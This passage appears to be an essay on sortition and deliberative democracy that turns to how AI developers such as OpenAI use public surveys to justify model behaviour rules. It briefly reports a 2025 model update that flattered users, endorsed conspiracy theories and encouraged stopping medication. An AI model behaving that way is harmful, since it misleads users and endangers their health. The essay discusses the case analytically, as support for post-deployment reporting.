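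Guerrero argues mainly that randomly chosen members would solve problems better than elected representatives do. He thinks most voters know too little about policy to tell whether their representatives are doing a good job, which leaves the representatives free to serve the rich and powerful. Members chosen at random would, in his view, owe their seats to nobody and have time to learn about policy.

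Guerrero also makes an argument about equality. In *Power Inversion Democracy*, he distinguishes an equal say in choosing officials from equal power over what the government does. Oprah Winfrey and the cook at a small-town diner each have one vote, but they differ enormously in money, social influence and ability to shape what other people believe. He thinks choosing representatives by lot would keep some of these differences from affecting political power. In the same essay, he considers keeping elections but weighting votes, so that a vote from someone in the least powerful hundredth of the population might count 100 times as much as a vote from someone in the most powerful hundredth.

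Landemore wants to put ordinary citizens at the center of government through randomly selected assemblies, online consultation and more direct democracy. In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, Landemore (2017) warns that deliberative democracy could become obsolete if its supporters tie it too closely to representative government, in which many people have lost faith. Her ideal is "representing and being represented in turn", which Mansbridge, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used as the title of their symposium on her work.

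A citizen's chance of ever serving depends on the size of the community. Greene (2026), in a review also titled *Lottocracy*, reports Guerrero's estimate that a citizen would have roughly a 12% chance of serving in her lifetime. His national legislatures would take in 3,000 people a year, or 180,000 over 60 years of adulthood, which in a country of 260 million adults gives each person about a 0.07% chance. Almost all of the 12% would have to come from other bodies. Taking turns may therefore be a realistic ideal for a town, but it isn't one for a national legislature.

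Kolodny raises a version of Lafont's point about the filter, asking why experts shouldn't decide if members can identify which ones are worth learning from. Guerrero answers that everyone should have an equal chance of deciding. Kolodny observes that a country could also give everyone an equal chance by drawing names among 18-year-olds and appointing the winners for life, and they would have far longer to learn their jobs. Yet this system would hardly seem more democratic than rule by experts, so an equal chance of ruling can't be all that people want from democracy.

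At any given time, about 99.997% of citizens would have no direct influence over national policy. Guerrero says they could still protest, petition and organize, but he also thinks most people's opinions about policy reflect ignorance or the influence of the powerful. Kolodny points out that well-informed members would then have reason to listen to the public only for facts about people's lives, and social scientists could collect those. In an election, citizens' judgments about policy count because choosing one party's program over another's limits what the government can do until the next election.

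Members chosen by lot would also never face reelection. The political theorist Hubertus Buchstein, who defends a limited role for them, cites evidence that they behave responsibly and feel accountable to their fellow citizens. Lafont replies that the evidence comes mostly from groups that only gave advice, and that people may behave differently once they have enough power to be worth corrupting. Ancient Athens examined its randomly selected magistrates at the end of their terms, and a modern state could do the same. Such a review might catch a member who took bribes, but it would not help citizens who thought that an honest member had made a bad law.

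Greene adds that people angry with the government would have no obvious outlet. In an election they can vote for a protest party, and a large enough protest vote may push other parties to change their programs, but a mass movement could win nothing comparable under random selection. Lafont, in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, doubts that randomly chosen citizens could replace parties, because they lack the expertise and continuity to develop a program covering many issues. She grants that rule by lot could make citizens politically equal and leave nobody dominating anyone else. But she thinks citizens with no way to influence decisions would have no reason to regard the laws as their own.

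### Four uses for a mini-public

Lafont wants governments to use mini-publics much more than they do. She distinguishes four uses, mostly by comparing the mini-public's conclusions with public opinion and existing law.

| Use | Situation | What the mini-public does |
|---|---|---|
| Contestatory | Its conclusion differs from majority opinion | Gives a minority evidence against the majority's view |
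| Vigilant | It agrees with the majority, but policy does not | Shows that officials are ignoring an informed majority |
| Anticipatory | The public has no opinion yet | Alerts people to what is at stake |
| Empowered | It has the power to decide | Makes a binding decision |

Lafont supports the contestatory, vigilant and anticipatory uses of deliberating samples. A minority that has always lost could point out that most members of a representative sample came to share its view after hearing both sides. Civil rights groups could submit such a finding to the US Supreme Court in a case about a disadvantaged group. It would address some of Chief Justice Rehnquist's complaints about the polls in *Atkins*, but not his objection that only legislatures and juries should count. Lafont would not let the finding settle the case, because even a well-informed majority may be hostile to an unpopular minority.

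Her example of a vigilant use is background checks for gun buyers, which she says 85% of Americans support but Congress has not enacted. Politicians can dismiss an ordinary poll by saying the public doesn't understand the difficulties. That excuse is less convincing if a sample has studied the difficulties and still wants the checks. The anticipatory use suits subjects such as gene editing or trade negotiations, where people may not realize a decision could affect their rights until it is too late to object.

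Fishkin doubts that mini-publics can accomplish much in these roles, and fears that without a direct connection to government they will amount to "mere talk". Lafont replies that campaigners who are already organized could use the mini-publics' findings, as they now use lawsuits, strikes and newspaper columns. This seems likely on gun control, which has many campaigners, but there may be none working on a little-known trade agreement.

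Lafont accepts some empowered uses. She would welcome Deliberation Day, since the whole country could take part in it. She also sees no democratic loss if a mini-public shares power with a body, such as a court, that already decides without asking the voters. And she accepts Ronald van Crombrugge's proposal for assemblies that citizens could call. Such an assembly would have some power, since parliament would consider only the proposals the assembly approved. But the public would choose what the assembly examined, and parliament would still make the law.

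Lafont's general advice is to change the public's mind instead of bypassing the public. Pettit had proposed that a commission including representatives of the public oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit a single horrific crime to win support for harsher sentences. Lafont answers that manipulation fails where the public has already settled a question, and cites European opposition to the death penalty. Her example is weaker than she suggests, because the French parliament abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls showed that most of the French wanted to keep it, and opinion turned against it only later. Still, voters could have removed the politicians responsible, which they could not have done with a randomly selected commission.

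### British Columbia and Ireland

British Columbia and Ireland each asked a mini-public for a recommendation and then let everyone vote. British Columbia's government set up a citizens' assembly on electoral reform with 160 members besides its chair. It drew a man and a woman by lot from those willing to serve in each of the 79 electoral districts, and added two Indigenous members. The members spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and holding public hearings. In October they voted 146 to 7 to recommend a single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates in districts that elect several representatives.

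In the referendum of May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts. But the government had required 60% of the total vote, so the old system stayed. The gap of nearly 38 points between the assembly and the electorate is what one would expect from Lafont's argument about the mirror. The members had studied the subject for months, while most voters had probably given it little thought.

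Under a 60% rule, one vote against a proposal counts as much as one and a half votes for it. Supporters of reform could complain that they had won a majority and still lost, and Singer's argument from an equal say does not obviously refute this complaint. But elected politicians who would have to face the voters again had set the rule, and everybody knew it before voting. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.1% supported a similar proposal. If the assembly's decision had been binding, the province would by then have been using an electoral system that most of its voters did not want.

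In Ireland, 66.9% of voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1983 that gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people, with a judge as chair, took up the subject in late 2016. In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the provision in full, and 64% favored allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then held its own hearings, and parliament drafted an amendment to remove the provision and let parliament regulate abortion. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved it.

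The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66.4% come from votes on different questions, but they are close enough to suggest that the assembly was a good guide to what the public would accept. This may be because the Irish had been arguing about abortion for 35 years, so the members learned less that other people didn't already know. Two cases are too few to show why one proposal passed and the other failed.

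The British Columbia and Irish cases are more informative about authority, because in both places the power to settle the matter came from a vote open to every citizen under rules officials had announced beforehand. In British Columbia, the support of 95% of the assembly was not enough to change the law. Irish voters had amended the same part of their constitution in 1992 without any assembly.

If the Irish assembly's decision had been binding, abortion law might have ended up much the same, and just as close to what most people wanted. But the approximately 724,000 people who voted against the amendment in 2018 would have had much less reason to accept the result, because they would have lost to about 60 strangers without a vote or a campaign in which to change anyone's mind.

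The British Columbia assembly decided for everyone else which alternative electoral system would be on the ballot, because the government had promised to put the assembly's proposal to voters unchanged. Before their final vote, the members chose the single transferable vote over a mixed system of local representatives and party lists by 123 to 31. Elected politicians had given them that power, and voters could still reject the proposal, but those who preferred the mixed system had no way to vote for it.

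## What AI developers can and cannot justify by public opinion

In British Columbia, politicians chose the subject, the assembly chose the proposal, and voters made the final decision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, kept all three roles for itself when it surveyed the public in 2025 about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. This survey is a better test of what a developer can claim than the imaginary poll of 1,000 adults, because OpenAI published its methods, admitted that it had not followed some of the participants' wishes, and did not announce that the public had decided.

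### How OpenAI ran its survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. They did not read OpenAI's Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. In one, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. They also rated criteria for a good response and could add their own.

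OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported each one. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks the survey could not reveal. OpenAI adopted some proposals,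 deferred others, and set the rest aside.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording made clear that this covers content for a broad audience on any political subject, including a particular politician or party. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI refused because this risked large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to move toward this but postponed it until it had done more research and product work. The final decision remained with the company, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes.

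### What 80% agreement means

The 80% figure is an average rate of agreement with the ranker, so it doesn't show that 80% of the public supports the Spec. The average would be the same whether every participant agreed with the ranker four times out of five, or four-fifths of them always agreed and the other fifth objected to every choice.

Some of the agreement is also luck. Four responses make six pairs, and a person ranking them at random would agree with the ranker on three pairs on average, or 50%. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as researchers often do, 80% means 4.8 pairs out of six, which is well above chance but less impressive than it sounds.

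A more serious problem is that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interprets the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI also acknowledges that a different model might have ranked the responses differently. The ranker's choices may therefore match people's partly because it has learned what people like, and to that extent the 80% figure is evidence about the model rather than the Spec.

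*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published more of the data. After cleaning, it covered 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 participants each. A random sample of 17 people would have a margin of error of 24 percentage points, and these participants were not a random sample. By pooling many prompts, the researchers could reach firmer conclusions about a whole section of the Spec, but those conclusions would depend more on which prompts OpenAI had chosen.

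The same paper reports a follow-up study of 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original survey. The other 297 were new participants from 31 countries. They ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts so the researchers could test whether criteria from the first round predicted what people would prefer. The response that scored higher on those criteria won just over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. Criteria can therefore describe a crowd's preferences fairly well but predict an individual member's poorly. Hitzig and colleagues say their data cannot support strong claims about people in general. They were testing a scoring method and did not ask the participants to approve any changes to the Spec.

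In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 people suggested and voted on principles for a model's behavior. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about half of the 75 resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on them performed as well as the original and showed less bias. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds no sign that companies have since meaningfully adopted democratic governance of how models behave.

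### The survey and the four components

The participants ranked responses but did not authorize any rules. OpenAI inferred rules from the rankings, though many different rules can fit the same ranking. In the hiring example, someone who ranked the response with a warning about discrimination law first may have wanted models to warn such managers, may have wanted models to refuse them, or may just have liked a short answer. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that the proposals may not match what the participants meant.

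OpenAI wanted the survey to make its decisions about how models behave more legitimate, but it warned that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people may find those parts hard to interpret. This warning is correct but too narrow. Participants would still have had no power to decide anything even if people had done every automated step by hand and explained it clearly.

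The survey also fell well short of giving people equal standing. Americans made up about a third of the participants, more than six times their share of the world's adults, and people who cannot read English could not take part. Better sampling could correct much of this. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes training models on ratings from people selected or weighted to match the public demographically, but acknowledges that such a match is "not a complete notion of democratic legitimacy".

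The survey did better on public reasoning than an ordinary poll, because participants could explain themselves and OpenAI published their explanations. But participants did not see the criteria that others had added. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted it to include relevant Islamic context. They might have worked out a compromise if they had met. The researchers' condensed list, which keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, contains neither criterion.

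In 2023, OpenAI described a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people "exchange opinions", according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site. The 2025 survey did not meet that definition.

OpenAI made itself somewhat easier to criticize by giving reasons for the proposals it turned down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a tool for transparency and accountability because people can use it to tell whether a surprising response is a mistake or a policy. The company says it has changed the Spec many times after public feedback. Yet staff from across OpenAI approve the final text, and no outsider can overrule or remove them. When OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026, it again acknowledged that it writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct its models, according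 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

### Whether a developer needs democratic authority

OpenAI could reply that it never needed the public's authority. A newspaper doesn't ask the public to vote on its style guide, and readers who dislike the paper can buy another, just as users can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's leaders made a version of this point in November 2026, when they wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "gives people choice". Users who stay can change much of what they dislike, because most of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply only until a user or developer asks for something else.

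*Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, makes a broader argument against calls to involve more people more deeply in decisions about AI. Himmelreich objects that such participation does not answer a real demand for legitimation, duplicates the work of existing institutions, and takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. He also argues that participants may overlook moral problems outside the question in front of them, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the calls.

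Several of these objections fit the developer's refusal. Governments already regulate poisons and pharmacies. A night cleaner has better uses for her weekend than discussing what a chatbot should say about them, and if she did attend, she might never think of the pharmacist. Himmelreich wants to make the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. He does not conclude that companies should be free to do as they like. His objection about duplication is therefore most convincing where such agencies exist and know what the companies are doing, and less convincing for a new kind of product that legislators have barely begun to regulate.

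The opposing case begins with scale, since more than a billion people now use AI. If a default led one user in 10,000 to act differently, it would change what 100,000 people did. OpenAI accepts that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. Many users will never change a setting, and switching to a rival helps little if the rivals refuse the same requests.

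A model's defaults can affect people who don't use it. If a model told a manager how to avoid hiring women without getting caught, the women who applied for the job could not protect themselves by canceling a subscription, because they might not have one. The same is true of voters who receive political messages tailored to them by someone else's model. The comparison with a newspaper's style guide fails in these cases because the people harmed did not choose the product.

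The argument that users can adjust the product is also limited because they can change defaults but cannot override the Spec's hard rules. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the rules users are least able to change. OpenAI has a reasonable defense, since hard rules mostly concern serious dangers, and a survey is a bad way to decide how much a model should tell people about making weapons. But that is a reason to let legislators and safety regulators set such rules, and it gives the company no authority of its own.

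How much authority a developer needs depends on whom a decision affects and whether they can avoid it. A developer needs no authority to choose a friendly tone for its model. It can probably also have the model decline questions about poisons without asking anyone, as a bookshop can decline to sell a book. But a company that decides how far its models may target individual voters, or that supplies a service people can no longer do without, has the kind of power that citizens usually want to control through public institutions.

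A company with that kind of power can't get democratic authority by collecting opinions and then deciding alone. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning a system with what people want from giving them collective control of it. How much control people have depends on who takes part and at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. OpenAI's participants influenced the wording of a document but had no control over it.

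Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to one of the postponed proposals seven weeks after the company published its survey. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he announced ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing new tools for dealing with mental health problems and the principle of treating "adult users like adults". When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

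Nobody elected OpenAI to restrict what adults do or to permit it, so its lack of a mandate is an argument for permission only if restricting adults needs more justification than leaving them alone. That view is plausible for erotica that an adult reads in private, but much less plausible for political messages aimed at other people, which many of the same participants also wanted.

### When the majority is wrong

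A developer may have a good reason to go against what most people want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target for AI. They report that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, and that majorities believe it in some countries. A model that followed majority opinion in those countries would recommend physical punishment. People also tend to reward a model for agreeing with them, even though they say they want accuracy.

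The paper proposes a minimum standard for every model, which it calls a floor. The model should be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, it could adapt to local preferences, such as how direct to be or how much weight to give to family in advice about old age.

Kazeev and Phan answer the objection that only negotiated rules have democratic legitimacy by distinguishing the legitimacy of the process that produces a norm from the quality of the norm. Majorities have often approved discriminatory rules. They add that a model "aligned" to public preferences really follows the preferences of whichever people a company happened to pay for ratings.

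The distinction is sound, but it applies to experts as well as to majorities. A company might choose an excellent rule without having any authority to impose it, just as Estlund argued that being right about justice does not give someone authority over others. Kazeev and Phan seem partly to recognize this, because they want developers to publish the floor and their reasons for it, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

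The floor also leaves many hard questions open. A pharmacist and a murderer both want an accurate, honest and competent answer about a poison, and in many places it would be lawful to give it to either. Someone still has to decide how much inconvenience to pharmacists is justified to prevent a given number of poisonings. A survey can help the developer understand how people see that choice, and the developer can have good reasons to follow or reject the majority's view, but it is responsible for the decision either way.

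### What a developer can use a survey for

A survey is good evidence of what people expect from a model if the sample and questions are sound. OpenAI separated proposals that would change a principle in its Model Spec from those that would only clarify one. For the clarifications, participants wanted what OpenAI already intended, but the Spec's wording was ambiguous. The change about political content was a clarification, and OpenAI didn't need a mandate to make its own document clearer.

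Surveys can also show a company what its staff have overlooked. One researcher at OpenAI inferred from participants' answers that they would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. It hardly matters for this purpose whether the participants are in the majority. A developer may learn more from one pharmacist who explains why he needs an answer than from 620 people who want a refusal.

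However, a survey reveals blind spots only on subjects its designers thought to include. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users reported that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and the company withdrew it about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for a permanent system of user reports. People would describe specific problems, an administrator would look for patterns, and enough similar reports would lead to action. The paper compares this to the US system for reporting vaccine side effects.

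A system like that would be better than relying on social media, where people pass on what is funny or shocking. The flattering update was both, and it affected nearly everyone. A refusal that causes trouble for a few thousand pharmacists would probably never spread that way. Dai and colleagues would let people affected by a product report problems even if they don't use it. Like a town hall, such a system can't show what most people think, but it lets anyone raise a subject the company left out.

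A company that consults the public has a duty to explain itself when it departs from the result, because it has used people's time and let them think their answers might matter. If it quotes the favorable results, it can't fairly ignore the rest. OpenAI met this duty reasonably well when it explained why it would not allow more tailored political content. The duty does not require a company to give in, and a good explanation may persuade some of the people who wanted something else.

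A company cannot use a survey to shift responsibility to the respondents. Suppose OpenAI had allowed tailored political content because participants in its study favored it, and a campaign had then used OpenAI's models to mislead millions of voters. It would be absurd to blame the participants, because nobody had asked them to think about that danger. OpenAI says its study recorded individual preferences about specific prompts, without necessarily considering wider effects such as large-scale targeted persuasion.

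The same applies if the developer's refusal does harm, for example if a nurse needs the information to treat a poisoned patient and does not get it in time. The 620 respondents who favored the refusal did not build the model, could not test it and cannot change it. They are also anonymous, so nobody could hold them accountable even if they deserved some of the blame. The developer knew more than they did and could have made an exception for hospitals.

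### Steps that would add authority

A developer that wanted more democratic authority for the refusal could take the following steps, listed from least to most authority added.

| Step | What the developer would do | What this would add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the questions and data | Release the questionnaire, all the results and the anonymous answers | Outsiders could check the figure and find results the company had ignored |
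| Fix the rules beforehand | Announce whom it will ask, how it will count and which result would change the model | The company could not choose a convenient population or count afterward |
| Promise to respond | Reply to every main finding by a set date, with reasons for rejecting any of them | Critics would have an official answer to dispute |
| Give up control of the agenda | Let an independent body or a public petition choose the questions | People could raise subjects the company would prefer to avoid |
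| Hold a binding vote | Let everyone in an agreed electorate vote, and carry out the result | Voters would make the decision themselves |
| Follow an enacted law | Apply a rule that an elected legislature has passed | People could challenge the rule in court and vote out its authors |

OpenAI took most of the first step and part of the third. If it took all of the first three steps, it would still choose the subject and make the decision, but it would find it harder to mislead people about either.

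In *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* (2024), Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr are wary of projects that let a sponsoring technology company gain legitimacy from public deliberation while keeping control of the process. Their concern applies to a careful forum, such as Meta's on AI agents, as much as to a crude poll. A company may find a well-run forum more useful than a poll for deflecting criticism, because critics have fewer faults to point out. An independent agenda would help, since critics could then raise the company's business model or its treatment of workers.

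The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues set out in 2025, rates organizations by how much decision-making power they have moved from their own leaders to a democratic process. At the bottom, leaders decide alone. A little higher, they use public input as information. At the upper levels, the process makes binding decisions and has growing control over which decisions it makes. The framework assesses the quality of the process separately, so an excellent deliberative poll that only advises a company would score well on quality but low on power. OpenAI's survey belongs near the bottom, among the processes that inform a company's decisions.

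Ovadya and colleagues think democratic processes are especially valuable for decisions with effects across society, which is compatible with Himmelreich's point that not everything needs a vote. A company could stay at a low level of their framework for tone and formatting and move to a higher one for political persuasion. The framework also makes it harder to use the word "democratic" loosely, because a company that claims to be democratic has to specify which power it has given up.

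A high turnout requirement can prevent binding user votes from transferring much power to users. Facebook promised in 2009 that votes on its policies would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88% opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have required around 300 million voters. The company made the changes and held no more votes.

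Facebook had set its rule beforehand and followed it, but hardly anyone could think that its users had authorized it to end their voting rights. A fairer rule would set a turnout threshold that voters could realistically reach. It would also specify whether people who don't use the product, such as the women in the hiring example, could vote.

A law deals with more of these problems than a vote held by a company could. Legislators represent people who don't use the product, and a law can bind every company in a market, so no developer would lose customers to a less careful rival by obeying it. But a legislature may take years to act and may listen mostly to lobbyists, and its authority ends at the border, while people in nearly every country may use the same model. A developer would therefore still have to make many decisions that no legislature had made, and should present them as its own.

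### What the developer could have announced

The developer in the original example reported the 62% correctly and then announced that the public had decided. If its reason for refusing is that an answer might help a poisoner, it could publish this statement instead:

> We hired a polling firm to ask 1,000 adults whether an AI model should refuse this kind of request, and 62% said it should. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which does not cover errors caused by the wording of the question or by differences between the people who answered and those who declined. The respondents did not discuss the question with one another, and we did not ask them to make the decision for us. We have decided that our model will refuse these requests because we think its answers could help someone poison another person. We considered the poll, among other things, but the decision and its consequences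 are our responsibility. We know the refusal will cause difficulties for some people, including pharmacists. We are publishing the questionnaire and the data. We will reply publicly to the main objections and review the decision in six months.

The first paragraph reports what the poll found and how far to trust it. The second gives users and engineers a reason they can examine and dispute, which the percentage alone did not. If 62% had wanted the model to answer, the company could have published nearly the same statement, with a fuller explanation of why it was refusing anyway.
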